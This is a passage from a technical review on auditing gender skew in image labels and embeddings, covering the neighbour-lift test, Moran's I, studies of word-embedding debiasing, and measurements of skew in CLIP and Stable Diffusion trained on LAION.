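But a demographic attribute such as gender affects which words occur together throughout a large body of text, so the vectors vary more along its direction than along a random one. Labels such as "congressman" and "congresswoman" differ in little besides gender, so they can be close neighbours and still have opposite skews.

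Gender's influence on the vectors also helps the auditor somewhat, because a large difference in gender limits how similar two labels can be. Two labels that differ by 1 along the gender direction can't have a similarity above 0.5. Highly similar labels therefore can't differ extremely in gender, but they can still differ by the moderate amounts that decide whether a label counts as skewed.

The gap also depends on a vector's length, which cosine similarity ignores. If the gender direction were the first axis in the earlier two-number example, "boxing" would score 4 on it and "boxing glove" 8, even though their cosine similarity is 0.99. Ethayarajh and colleagues give a related warning against scaling vectors to length 1 before removing gender from them, because the scaled vectors may no longer reproduce the original counts.

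The fit is loosest for rare labels. Pennington and colleagues designed GloVe to give less weight to pairs that rarely co-occur, because their counts are noisy. A pair with a count of 100 or more gets full weight, a count of 10 gets 18%, and a count of 1 gets 3%. If "mouthguard" hardly ever occurs near "man" or "woman", training does little to make its vector match those two counts. The vectors people download are also sums of each word's v and c, so the bound applies to them only loosely.

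### From text to pictures

The argument so far covers only the text used to train the embedding. Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe on Wikipedia, newswire and web pages, whereas the auditor's gaps come from a collection of pictures or a model that labels them. The bound is informative about those gaps only if "man" and "woman" occur with labels in pictures roughly as they do in text. The two could differ because writers may well mention that a nurse is a man when readers would assume otherwise, while a photograph shows the nurse's gender whether or not it is expected.

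Employment figures give one indication of how well text reflects the world outside it. Valentini and colleagues compared the gender associations of occupations in Wikipedia with the share of women in those occupations in the United States, and found a correlation of about 0.7 whether they used GloVe, word2vec or PMI. This agreement is substantial but leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Photographs may match text more or less closely than employment figures do.

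An auditor could avoid this mismatch by training an embedding on the audited collection's own labels. But the argument would then be circular, as it is with averaged image embeddings, because the shared skew would have helped make the labels' embeddings similar.

The derivation also concerns the gap in PMI, while Aka and colleagues recommend nPMI. Because nPMI also depends on how rare a label is, two labels with the same PMI gap could still have different nPMI gaps, which are what the auditor ranks by.

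### Indirect co-occurrence

A label can also acquire a skew from the labels it appears with. Ethayarajh and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the gender associations of words in Wikipedia with those in word2vec vectors trained on it. If the vectors fitted the counts perfectly, the associations would be equal. For 200 randomly chosen words that they expected to be neutral, the average size of the association hardly changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. Negative values indicate an association with women. "Nurse" went from −0.19 to −1.05, and "architect" went from −0.06 to 0.16.

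They attribute the increase to second-order similarity, in which two words become closer because they occur near the same other words. For example, "nurse" can move closer to "she" because both occur near some of the same words.

Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, traced which shared words have this effect. They rebuilt word2vec vectors so that each number corresponded to one context word, then looked for the context words that contributed most to an occupation's measured gender bias. The words that most strongly linked "nurse" to women included "midwife", "matron" and "nursing". Those that most strongly linked "CEO" to men included "billionaire" and "banker". Several of these words are not gendered in meaning, so part of what looks like a gender association is an association with other occupations or with wealth.

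A model trained on captioned pictures might acquire skews in a similar way. If photographs of boxing rings show them empty, the label "boxing ring" may rarely occur directly with "man". But if the captions also mention boxing, and most pictures of boxing show men, the model may still come to associate boxing rings with men. Girrbach and colleagues describe this kind of spread between words that often occur together. They measured only direct co-occurrence, which accounted for much but not all of the gender bias in their models, and left indirect co-occurrence to future work. They suggest using label propagation for it, a family of methods that pass values along the links of a network.

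If skews spread in this way, neighbouring labels might share them, because labels that appear together or alongside the same other labels often have similar embeddings. How strong this effect is in image models is an open question. Indirect links also make it hard to keep gender out of the grouping by deleting the gender direction from the embeddings. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that stereotyped words still cluster by gender after this deletion, with "nurse" close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

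Rekabsaz and colleagues argue that direct co-occurrence measures a label's skew more accurately than reading it from the embedding. For word2vec, co-occurrence followed the share of women in 96 US occupations somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.65 for the best method based on similarity. But similarity did slightly better with GloVe on a smaller set of 40 occupations, at 0.61 against 0.57.

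A stronger reason to measure the gaps separately is that an embedding doesn't show whether an association is direct or indirect, as Valentini and colleagues note. They also acknowledge that indirect associations help when data are sparse. A rare label may have too few pictures with people to measure its gap reliably, and the gaps in neighbouring labels may then be the best available reason to collect more pictures.

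### Measuring the neighbour lift

An auditor who has calculated the gap and embedding for every label can test whether similar labels tend to share a skew. Suppose the auditor has flagged 400 of 20,000 labels, or 2%, as leaning strongly towards men. The ten nearest neighbours of each flagged label make 4,000 neighbours in all, and 1,200 of these, or 30%, are also flagged. The lift is the share among neighbours divided by the overall share, here 30% / 2% = 15. If closeness were unrelated to skew, the lift would be about 1.

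This adapts a test from information retrieval, the study of searching document collections. Voorhees (1985), in *The Cluster Hypothesis Revisited*, tested whether similar documents tend to be relevant to the same queries. For each relevant document, she found the five most similar documents and counted how many were also relevant.

An older test compared how similar pairs of relevant documents were with how similar mixed pairs were, where only one document was relevant. Voorhees objected that mixed pairs are far more numerous, so even if only a small fraction of them are very similar, a relevant document's nearest neighbours can all be non-relevant. The same problem arises with labels when only 2% of them are flagged. In INSPEC, a collection on electrical engineering, the older test clearly separated the two kinds of pairs, yet 46% of relevant documents had no relevant document among their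 five nearest neighbours.

Her results for four collections also allow estimates of the lift in each. These estimates are rough because queries with many relevant documents count for more in the neighbour figures than in the overall share.

| Collection | Relevant share of all documents | Relevant share of the five nearest neighbours | Approximate lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MED (biomedicine) | 2.2% | 59% | 26 |
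| CACM (computer science) | 0.5% | 30% | 62 |
| CISI (documentation) | 3.4% | 22% | 7 |
| INSPEC (electrical engineering) | 0.3% | 23% | 89 |

INSPEC has the highest lift, but more than three quarters of the neighbours are irrelevant. Voorhees concluded that the hypothesis held for MED, failed for CISI and held to a limited extent for the other two. An auditor should likewise look at both the lift, which measures how much better the neighbours are than random labels, and the share, which indicates how many candidates will probably turn out to be skewed. In the example with a lift of 15, an auditor who flagged every neighbour without measuring each one would be wrong 70% of the time.

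Voorhees also found that, in searches, picking individual documents from the best clusters nearly always worked better than returning whole clusters, even in MED. By analogy, this suggests measuring each label in a cluster rather than flagging them all.

The test is purely local, a limitation identified in *A New Measure of the Cluster Hypothesis* (2009). Relevant documents can have relevant neighbours and still lie in many small groups far apart. With labels, a search through neighbours might go from "boxing" to "boxing glove" and back but never reach a separate group around "judo". A high lift therefore doesn't mean that a search from one seed label will find the whole family.

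### Moran's I

The neighbour lift depends on where the auditor draws the line for flagging a label. Moran's I, a statistic from geography, uses the gaps themselves. With weights based on nearest neighbours, as in *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026), the formula is

I = (N / W) × Σ w(i,j) (a(i) − ā)(a(j) − ā) / Σ (a(i) − ā)²

N is the number of labels, a(i) is the gap of label i, and ā is the average gap. The weight w(i,j) is 1 if label j is among the k nearest neighbours of label i and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. The first sum runs over all pairs of labels and the second over all labels. The rspatial tutorial *Spatial autocorrelation* describes the formula as not much more than an expanded correlation coefficient. The formula's value is positive when the gaps of neighbouring labels tend to be on the same side of the average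 and negative when they tend to be on opposite sides.

Four labels from the earlier example have gaps of 0.26 ("boxing"), 0.22 ("wrestling"), −0.16 ("dance") and −0.25 ("ballet"). The average gap is 0.0175, so their differences from the average are 0.2425, 0.2025, −0.1775 and −0.2675. With k = 1, "boxing" and "wrestling" are each other's nearest neighbour, and so are "dance" and "ballet". Multiplying the two differences within each pair gives 0.0491 and 0.0475. Each product counts twice, once in each direction, for a total of 0.193. The squared differences add up to 0.203, and N / W is 4 / 4, so I is 0.193 / 0.203, or about 0.95.

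To test whether such a value could be due to chance, the auditor keeps the labels in place, shuffles the gaps among them and recalculates I many times. With four labels, there are only three possible results.

| Gaps that end up next to each other | Moran's I |
|---|---|
| boxing and wrestling, dance and ballet | 0.95 |
| boxing and dance, wrestling and ballet | −0.96 |
| boxing and ballet, wrestling and dance | −0.99 |

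A third of all shuffles give 0.95, so this high value is not evidence of a pattern. The three results average −1/3, which matches the textbook chapter *Moran's I*, where the expected value without any pattern is −1/(N − 1). With all ten labels from the earlier example and k = 2, Moran's I is about 0.48, compared with an expected −0.11. With 20,000 labels, the expected value is practically zero. A realistic test might use 50 neighbours and 999 shuffles, as *ndscape* (2026) does in studying ways to break a classification problem into two-way choices.

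The auditor should enter the gaps without first setting small ones to zero. *TopoLM* (2024), a study of a language model with a brain-like layout, avoids such thresholds because they create patches of identical zeros and artificially raise the result. Comparing each embedding with its own shuffles is safer than comparing I between two embeddings. *Measuring Segregation via Analysis on Graphs* (Duchin, 2021) shows that the range of possible values depends on the network of neighbours, particularly on how many links each point has. In a nearest-neighbour network, some labels may be neighbours of hundreds of others and some of none.

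Noise in the gaps can make both tests miss a real pattern. Valentini and colleagues give an approximate standard error for a PMI gap, √(1/f + 1/g), where f and g are the label's counts with the two groups. For "boxing glove", with counts of 400 and 50, the standard error is 0.15, so the 95% interval around its gap of 2.08 runs from about 1.8 to 2.4. "Mouthguard", with counts of 8 and 1, has the same gap, but its interval runs from about 0 to 4.2. If many labels are as rare as "mouthguard", neighbouring labels with the same underlying skew will often have different measured gaps. Requiring a minimum number of images per label reduces this problem.

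Overlapping images have the opposite effect. "Boxing" and "boxing glove" often apply to the same photographs, so if those photographs happen to include unusually many men, both gaps go up. To avoid this, the auditor can split the images at random, calculate each label's gap from one half and its neighbours' gaps from the other, and run either test. For Moran's I, this requires a two-variable version, which compares one quantity at each point with a different quantity at its neighbours. *ndscape* also uses this version.

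## Experiments on word embeddings

Word embeddings offer a simple way to test whether similar labels share a skew, with words standing in for labels. A researcher calculates the gender skew of thousands of words, finds each word's neighbours or cluster, and checks whether the skews agree. In most of these experiments, the skew also comes from the embedding rather than from counts of people or pictures, so they test only an assumption behind the audit procedure.

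### Clustering the most gendered words

The usual way to measure bias in an embedding comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). The paper takes ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she", subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, and finds the main direction that the ten differences share. It uses several pairs because a single word can have unrelated meanings, as "man" does when it is a verb or an exclamation. A word's position along this gender direction is the measure of its bias. The paper's debiasing method removes this component from every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother".

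Gonen and Goldberg tested how much gender information such methods leave behind. They used a word2vec embedding debiased in this way and a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, so that users could drop that number. Excluding words like "mother" left 26,189 words in the first embedding and 47,698 in the second. They measured each word's bias before debiasing, took the 500 words most biased towards each gender, and used k-means to divide these 1,000 words into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and used it to predict the gender of the other 4,000.

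| Test | word2vec | word2vec, debiased | GloVe | GloVe, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of a word's bias with its neighbours' | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Gonen and Goldberg explain the small effect of debiasing by pointing out that most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were.

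### Extreme words and ordinary ones

The clustering test behind the high accuracies in the first row used only the most biased words, about 4% of the first vocabulary and 2% of the second. The most female-biased included "petite" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "burly" and "journeyman". Leaving out the words in between made the two groups easier to separate with k-means.

Among the ten invented labels from the earlier example, "boxing" and "boxing glove" lean most towards men, and "ballet" and "dance" lean most towards women. Any sensible algorithm would separate these four perfectly. "Kickboxing", unlike the other fighting labels, has a gap close to zero, so it would never enter the test. But an auditor mostly wants to know how well neighbours predict the skew of ordinary labels, including "kickboxing".

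The correlations in the table are more relevant because they are not limited to the extremes. For each word, Gonen and Goldberg calculated the share of male-biased or female-biased words among its nearest neighbours and compared it with the word's own bias. A correlation of 0.741 means that the neighbours account for about 55% of the variation in bias. Guessing a word's bias from its neighbours would typically give an error about a third smaller than guessing the average every time. For professions in the debiased word2vec embedding, the error would be only about a fifth smaller.

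That is accurate enough to help decide which labels to check, but not to replace checking them. Some correlation is also expected, because the bias and the neighbours are both computed from the same vectors.

### Groups of names and groups of words

Swinger and colleagues designed their algorithm to find biases without requiring users to specify a sensitive attribute. They took US first names, removed those that are also common words, such as "May", and used k-means++ to sort the rest into 12 groups by their embeddings. The groups reflected gender, ethnicity and age, although the algorithm had no data on any of these. In word2vec, one group was 98% female, another was 4% female, and a third was 70% Hispanic.

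The algorithm then goes through the 64 word clusters. It assigns each word in a cluster to the closest name group and picks the three words in each group with the highest score:

score = (group average − average of all groups) · (word − cluster average)

The first bracket contains name vectors and the second contains word vectors. A word scores highly if it differs from the rest of its cluster in the same direction as the group's names differ from other names. In a cluster of food words, for example, the score picks out the foods most associated with each group, rather than the words most associated with food.

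Twelve groups and 64 clusters give up to 768 associations, and some would look strong by chance because the algorithm always picks the best three words. To account for this, Swinger and colleagues randomly rotated the name vectors 10,000 times and repeated the selection each time. A rotation preserves the distances among the names but breaks any alignment between names and words. The p-value is roughly the share of rotations that score at least as high as the real data. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

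US crowd workers evaluated the 12 highest-scoring word clusters from each embedding. They first had to match 36 names to the 12 groups, and only the 37% who got more than half right could continue. At least 18 of them then matched each set of three words to the name group that society would stereotypically associate with it. They chose from about eight groups on average, so guessing would succeed about one time in eight. The most common answer agreed with the algorithm 65% of the time. Workers also rated how offensive the associations were.

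| Embedding | Significant associations | Crowd agreed | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

GloVe produced the most associations but the lowest agreement. An association can therefore be statistically significant in an embedding without matching a stereotype that people recognise.

Words from the same cluster often went to very different name groups. In word2vec's sports cluster, "volleyball" and "gymnast" went to a group that was 98% female, while "cornerback" and "wide receiver" went to one that was 5% female. In the occupations cluster, "dietitian" went to the first group and "cab driver" to the second. An auditor who found that "volleyball" skewed towards women and flagged every sports word would have been wrong about "cornerback". However, the algorithm is designed to find extremes within each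 cluster, so its output does not show how common such differences are.

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used a collection of online biographies to check whether the name groups reflect real demographic differences or just quirks of the embeddings. They clustered the name embeddings into 12 groups and took each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography, a source outside the embedding. Two clusters contained mostly women, one contained mostly men, and most of the others were more balanced. The comparison with race is weaker evidence because the researchers had to infer race from the names.

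### Measuring the skew from counts

Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, separated the two measurements more. They calculated skew by counting words in texts about women and texts about men, and used an embedding only to group the words. They studied two collections, 15,917 articles from celebrity magazines and 283,973 student reviews of computer science professors. In each, they balanced the amount of text about women and men, then kept the words that occurred significantly more often with one gender. This gave them more than 500 words from the magazines and more than 200 from the reviews, which they clustered with k-means.

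| Cluster | Sample words | Words associated with women : men |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (magazines) | gown, skirt, neckline | 25 : 0 |
| Films (magazines) | film, role, project | 4 : 16 |
| Partners (magazines) | boyfriend, hubby, wife | 15 : 7 |
| Communication (reviews) | email, response, answer | 13 : 0 |
| Course content (reviews) | material, concept, topic | 1 : 8 |
| People (reviews) | teacher, lady, guy | 5 : 7 |

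If each word were equally likely to be associated with women or men, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13% of the time, and a split of 25 to 0 would practically never occur. So some groups of similar words share a skew too strong to be due to chance, while others are mixed.

The cluster of partner words has mixed skews because articles about women mention "boyfriend" and "hubby", while articles about men mention "girlfriend" and "wife". These words are close in meaning because they describe the same relationship, but they differ in whose partner they describe, so collecting more text would not make their skews agree.

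These ratios have two limitations. Chang and McKeown discarded words without a significant gender association before clustering, so the 25 to 0 ratio towards women for clothing leaves out any neutral clothing words, and there may have been many. The clusters were only moderately coherent. When annotators saw four words from one cluster and one random word, they picked out the random word 53% of the time for the magazines and 49% for the reviews, against 20% by chance.

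### How much gender contributes to similarity

Two words can be similar partly because both are associated with the same gender. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, call this "illicit proximity". To measure it, they use a quantity called indirect bias, which compares the similarity of two words before and after removing the gender direction:

indirect bias = (similarity before − similarity after) / similarity before

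Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have length 1 and a similarity of 0.60, and each has a position of −0.3 along the gender direction. Gender contributes (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09 to their similarity. Removing it leaves 0.51, and rescaling the shortened vectors to length 1 gives 0.51 / 0.91, or about 0.56. The similarity falls by about 0.04, so the indirect bias is 0.04 / 0.60, or about 7%. Debiasing changes so little because most of the similarity between even two clearly gendered words comes from things other than gender.

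Kumar and colleagues' overall measure, the Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate (GIPE), calculates the share of each word's 100 nearest neighbours whose indirect bias exceeds a threshold. It then averages these shares over all the words, giving up to double weight to words that are often gender-linked neighbours of others. For a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia, GIPE was 0.115 with a threshold of 3%, 0.038 with 5% and 0.015 with 7%. At the 5% threshold, a notable part of the closeness is due to the gender direction for only about four of a word's 100 neighbours on average.

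The paper's own debiasing method, RAN-Debias, pushes each word away from neighbours with an indirect bias above 5% while keeping it close to its original position. This reduced GIPE at the 5% threshold to 0.006, compared with 0.015 for the 2016 method. Part of this reduction is expected, because RAN-Debias directly targets the neighbours that GIPE counts. The ranks of individual neighbours show more clearly what changes.

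| Neighbour of "nurse" | Rank in GloVe | Rank after the 2016 method | Rank after RAN-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| midwife | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| practitioner | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| woman | 25 | 144 | 97 |
| housekeeper | 29 | 54 | 152 |

An auditor who took the ten nearest neighbours of "nurse" would get "midwife" and "practitioner" from all three embeddings. With 50 neighbours, the auditor would get "housekeeper" only from the original embedding. Kumar and colleagues regard "housekeeper" as too close to "nurse" because of gender. But an auditor looking for labels that lean towards women would probably want to check it, and debiasing makes it harder to find.

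### Why the agreement is partly circular

An invented example shows what goes wrong if the auditor treats such neighbours as evidence that a topic is skewed. Each label has three numbers. The first two represent the kind of work, and the third represents gender, with negative values meaning an association with women. "Nurse" is (3, 1, −2).

| Label | Invented embedding | Similarity to "nurse" | Similarity without the third number |
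|---|---|---|---|
| receptionist | (1, 3, −2) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| surgeon | (3, 1, 1) | 0.64 | 1.00 |

"Receptionist" is the nearest neighbour of "nurse" only because both have the same gender number. Suppose the auditor now counts pictures and finds that "receptionist" also leans towards women. This finding is valid, and the auditor might have missed it without the search. But the auditor can't conclude that labels for similar work share the skew, because the search tends to return labels with the same gender association. It also left out "surgeon", which describes work more similar to nursing and might have been an exception. A family built this way can look more uniform than the topic is.

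How serious this circularity is depends on where the skew comes from. *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* is almost entirely circular. It calculates each word's skew from the embedding, clusters the most skewed words for women and for men separately, tests the clusters for gender bias in the same embedding, and keeps only those that pass. Every remaining cluster must therefore be skewed. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of describing an online community's biases, but the result can't show that similar words tend to share a skew.

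Chang and McKeown's design is less circular because they measured the skew from word counts. But they trained the embedding on the same texts, so the gender of the people discussed could still have influenced which words were close together. An audit that counts pictures and takes its embedding from unrelated text is even less circular, though some circularity remains because text and pictures can reflect the same stereotypes.

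Gender can also link words from unrelated topics. Of the two sports words "volleyball" and "cornerback", Swinger and colleagues found that the one nearer to "hostess" in word2vec was "volleyball", and the one nearer to "cab driver" was "cornerback". They compared pairs of name groups across pairs of word clusters and found the same kind of alignment in 99% of 2,713 cases. A high figure is unsurprising because they had chosen the words for their associations with names, but the result shows that these links don't depend on having names or words like "she" in the data.

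### Why removing gender is not a cure

An auditor might try to break the circle by removing gender from the embedding before looking for neighbours. The 2016 method removes a single direction, and the clustering results show that this is not enough. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed more directions from GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings. They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether one set of words is closer than another to, for example, male names rather than female names. Removing the first gender direction reduced words' positions along it to almost zero, but the WEAT associations did not disappear. Removing further directions affected those associations inconsistently and changed words' neighbours more and more.

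*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) provides a counterexample to the claim that clusters survive debiasing. It removes a different direction from GloVe, the difference between the average vectors of female-biased and male-biased words. It then repeats the test with two k-means clusters and scores their match with gender by the V-measure, which is 0% when both clusters contain the same mix of genders and 100% when they separate the genders perfectly. After one removal, the score was 0.53%. This is a real improvement, but k-means works with averages, and the method makes the two averages equal. Other gender information can remain in how the words are arranged around those averages.

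Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, went further and tried to make the whole distributions of male-biased and female-biased words indistinguishable. They used 21,996 words from GloVe. Before they removed the gender information, a classifier could tell the two groups apart with 100% accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy was 51.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. But the removal also changed the words' neighbourhoods considerably. For each word, they compared the nearest half of the vocabulary before and after the removal, and the two halves overlapped by 76%, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

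Better methods may reduce this loss, but they can't remove the conflict between erasing an attribute and keeping information related to it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that, under certain conditions, one can remove a sensitive attribute completely and keep everything else. One condition is that the rest of the information is statistically independent of the attribute. Otherwise, they explain, some of what one wants to keep will reveal the attribute. Occupations violate this condition. If most nurses are women, knowing that a word means "nurse" helps to predict its gender association.

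Removing all gender information from the embedding would also defeat the purpose of an audit. If a label's position did not help to predict its skew, the neighbours of a skewed label would be no more likely to share that skew than random labels. The auditor can still judge each label soundly by using the pictures to measure every candidate's gap, and comparing the candidates with those from a hand-built taxonomy can show where the embedding has skewed the selection towards one gender.

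### Current embedding models

These clustering and neighbour results come from embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. Studies of newer text embedding models mostly measure gender associations directly, without examining neighbours. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) tested nine models, including ones from OpenAI, Cohere and Amazon, on occupations such as "nurse" and "CEO". All nine associated some occupations with gendered words, but the pattern varied by model.

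*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied the WEAT to two newer models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. It compared 20 "agentic" job postings, which stress traits such as assertiveness, with 20 "communal" ones, which stress traits such as caring for others. The communal postings were closer to female words by 1.01 to 1.45 standard deviations, depending on the model and on whether the test used job titles or full descriptions.

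Gender associations therefore persist in newer models, and so does the risk of circularity. But a large average difference between two sets of 20 postings does not show how often a label's ten nearest neighbours share its skew. The correlation of 0.741 comes from a word2vec model released in 2013, so an auditor using a newer model would need to measure the neighbour lift on the labels in question.

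## Measurements across thousands of labels

Tests on word embeddings mostly measure how people use words in text. To find out whether related labels share a skew in a particular dataset or model, researchers have to measure each label there, and several have done so on a large scale. None of the five studies below took a skewed label, looked up its nearest neighbours and counted how many shared its skew. They therefore test only assumptions behind the audit procedure, though one produced measurements that could be used to test the procedure itself.

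### From training pictures to trained models

Girrbach and colleagues made the largest of these measurements, using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. An object detector found the people in the pictures, and a classifier labelled each as female, male, mixed or unclear. Two human annotators checked 648 of the results and found that the classifier never confused women with men, although it sometimes assigned a gender where they thought it was unclear.

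The labels in this study are words for people. A list of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", supplied 2,261 of them. Guilbeault and colleagues used that list to study gender bias in online image search. Another 356 came from So-B-IT, a list of words that could do harm if a model links them to one demographic group. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compiled So-B-IT in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. Both counts include only words that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M.

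To measure a label's skew in the data, Girrbach and colleagues collected the captions containing the label and kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men. The skew is the share of these pictures that show women. Leaving out mixed pictures matters because a caption describes the whole picture, so "sailor" could refer to either person in a picture of a man and a woman.

To measure the skew in CLIP, they compared the embedding of the word with the embeddings of pictures of women and men:

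model skew = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

They gave Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". For each label, they kept up to 100 pictures of exactly one person whose gender a model could recognise, and calculated the share of women.

| Model | Correlation with skew in the data | Variation explained |
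|---|---|---|
| CLIP, tested with pictures from LAION-400M | 0.84 | 71% |
| CLIP, tested with two other picture sets | 0.75 and 0.80 | 57% and 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.80 | 63% |

The CLIP results in the table are for Guilbeault and colleagues' categories, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models. Correlations were lower for the So-B-IT words. Girrbach and colleagues think this is because So-B-IT includes more general words, such as adjectives, which often occur in captions unrelated to people.

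A linear fit to the gender skew in the training pictures predicts about 60 to 70% of the variation in the model's gender skew. So if related labels share a skew in the pictures, they will tend to share it in the model. But the result doesn't show that related labels do share a skew in the pictures, because each label's skew in the model was compared only with that same label's skew in the pictures.

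Predictions for single labels can also be far off. A prediction that explains 64% of the variation still has a typical error 60% as large as the error from guessing the average for every label. An auditor who has counted the training pictures would therefore still need to test the model.

The Stable Diffusion comparison has another weakness. The model's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, and Girrbach and colleagues assumed that the two collections have similar skews.

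### Where data and models disagree

Some labels lean towards one gender in the data and towards the other in the model. If both skews followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of such labels would be arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the skews. At r = 0.80, an auditor who relied on the data alone would get the direction wrong for about 20% of labels, though most of these would have small skews.

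Where the models really differ from the data, they tend to lean towards men. Labels that appear about equally often with women and men in the data tend to lean towards men in CLIP, and many labels that appear mostly with women still produce mostly pictures of men in Stable Diffusion. When Girrbach and colleagues fitted curves instead of straight lines, they explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation.

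They attribute the rest to more complex effects of the data or to models amplifying bias. Indirect co-occurrence, which they did not measure, matters most for a search through neighbours. If a model's skews spread between related labels, a label's neighbours would help predict its skew even after accounting for its own picture count.

A researcher could test this with the same measurements by taking the skew measured in the model for each label, subtracting the skew predicted from the data, and calculating Moran's I on the differences. A clearly positive value would mean that labels with similar meanings deviate from the prediction in similar ways. A value near zero would suggest that a label's neighbours add little information beyond the counts. Girrbach and colleagues provide their gender labels on request to researchers who accept the terms of use.

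### Whether words of one type lean the same way

Girrbach and colleagues looked at two groups of related words: 59 crime words, such as "burglar" and "fraud", and 42 personality traits. All the crime words except "felony" leaned towards men in both the data and CLIP. Most of the personality traits leaned towards men too.

Within each group, however, the skew in the data was only weakly related to the skew in the model. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words. Another reason may be that nearly all the words in a group lean the same way, which leaves less variation to explain. An auditor who knows that a word is about crime could tell which way it probably leans, but the data skew would be little help in working out which crime words are most skewed in the model.

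Hamidieh and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison across more types. So-B-IT has 374 words, grouped into ten types of bias in the paper's abstract but nine in its full word list. The researchers put each word into a caption, such as "a photo of an ambitious person", and compared the caption with the face photographs in the training portion of FairFace, a dataset with labels for gender and seven racial groups. They scored each word using the same kind of standardised difference as the formula above. The model was OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, trained on a larger LAION collection.

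They report the highest-scoring word of each type for men and for women. With only two gender groups, a word's score for women is its score for men with the sign reversed, so these two words have the highest and lowest scores of their type. In the table below, a positive score means the word leans towards men.

| Type | Word leaning most towards women | Word leaning most towards men | Range of scores |
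|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | abnormal | terrorist | −0.02 to 0.75 |
| Education and employment | underrepresented | rich | −0.21 to 0.62 |
| Behaviour | bossy | ambitious | −0.60 to 0.53 |
| Portrayal in media | sassy | barbaric | −0.71 to 0.43 |
| Appearance | pretty | handsome | −0.68 to 1.19 |
| Occupation | princess | delivery man | −1.09 to 0.95 |

Practically no criminal-justice word leans towards women, which fits the finding about crime words in LAION-400M. The two results are not fully independent, because Girrbach and colleagues built their crime list from Hamidieh and colleagues' words. Occupations, at the other extreme, lean both ways, so an auditor who started from "delivery man" and flagged every occupation as leaning towards men would be badly wrong about "princess".

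The ranges don't show how the other words are spread between the two ends. The types are also much broader than a set of nearest neighbours. A search from "delivery man" might return "trucker" and "mover", both in So-B-IT, but probably wouldn't return "princess".

Narrower groups can also be mixed. Hamidieh and colleagues counted gendered pronouns in LAION-400M captions that mentioned one of seven occupations. These seven are not typical, because they were chosen for the strong gender stereotypes CLIP showed for them. Female pronouns made up 72% of the count for "maid" and 66% for "housekeeper", which have similar meanings, but only 32% for "porter", another service job.

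Labels that share a gender skew can differ in their racial skew. Among the criminal-justice words, "terrorist" had the highest score for Middle Eastern faces, at 1.05, while "felon" had the highest for Black faces and "psychopath" for white ones. "Maid" and "homemaker" both retrieved mostly women, but more than half of the faces for "homemaker" were of Indian women. An auditor who has found a group of labels with the same gender skew therefore has to measure those labels again for race.

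### Scoring groups of topics directly

In another part of their study, Girrbach and colleagues scored groups of similar topics instead of single words. They had a model describe each of the roughly 200 million people it had found, and turned each description into an embedding. They trained sparse autoencoders on these embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. For example, one feature might be active mainly for descriptions of people in boxing rings.

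They took 2,392 topics from two existing lists and matched each feature to the five topics with the most similar embeddings. They also counted how often each feature was active for each of 14 groups, such as East Asian men. The features then connect a group g with a topic t:

P(g,t) = Σ P(F) × P(g|F) × P(t|F)

The sum is over all features F. P(F) is how often the feature is active, P(g|F) is the group's share of those cases, and P(t|F) is the topic's share of the feature, based on similarity. The score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the group and the topic.

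Suppose there are only two features, with P(F) of 0.2 and 0.8. Men make up 90% of the cases for the first and 45% for the second, and "boxing" makes up 50% and 5%. P(men, boxing) is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.05, or 0.108. P(men) is 0.54 and P(boxing) is 0.14, so if the two were independent, P(men, boxing) would be 0.54 × 0.14, or 0.0756. The PMI is the natural logarithm of 0.108 / 0.0756, or about 0.36.

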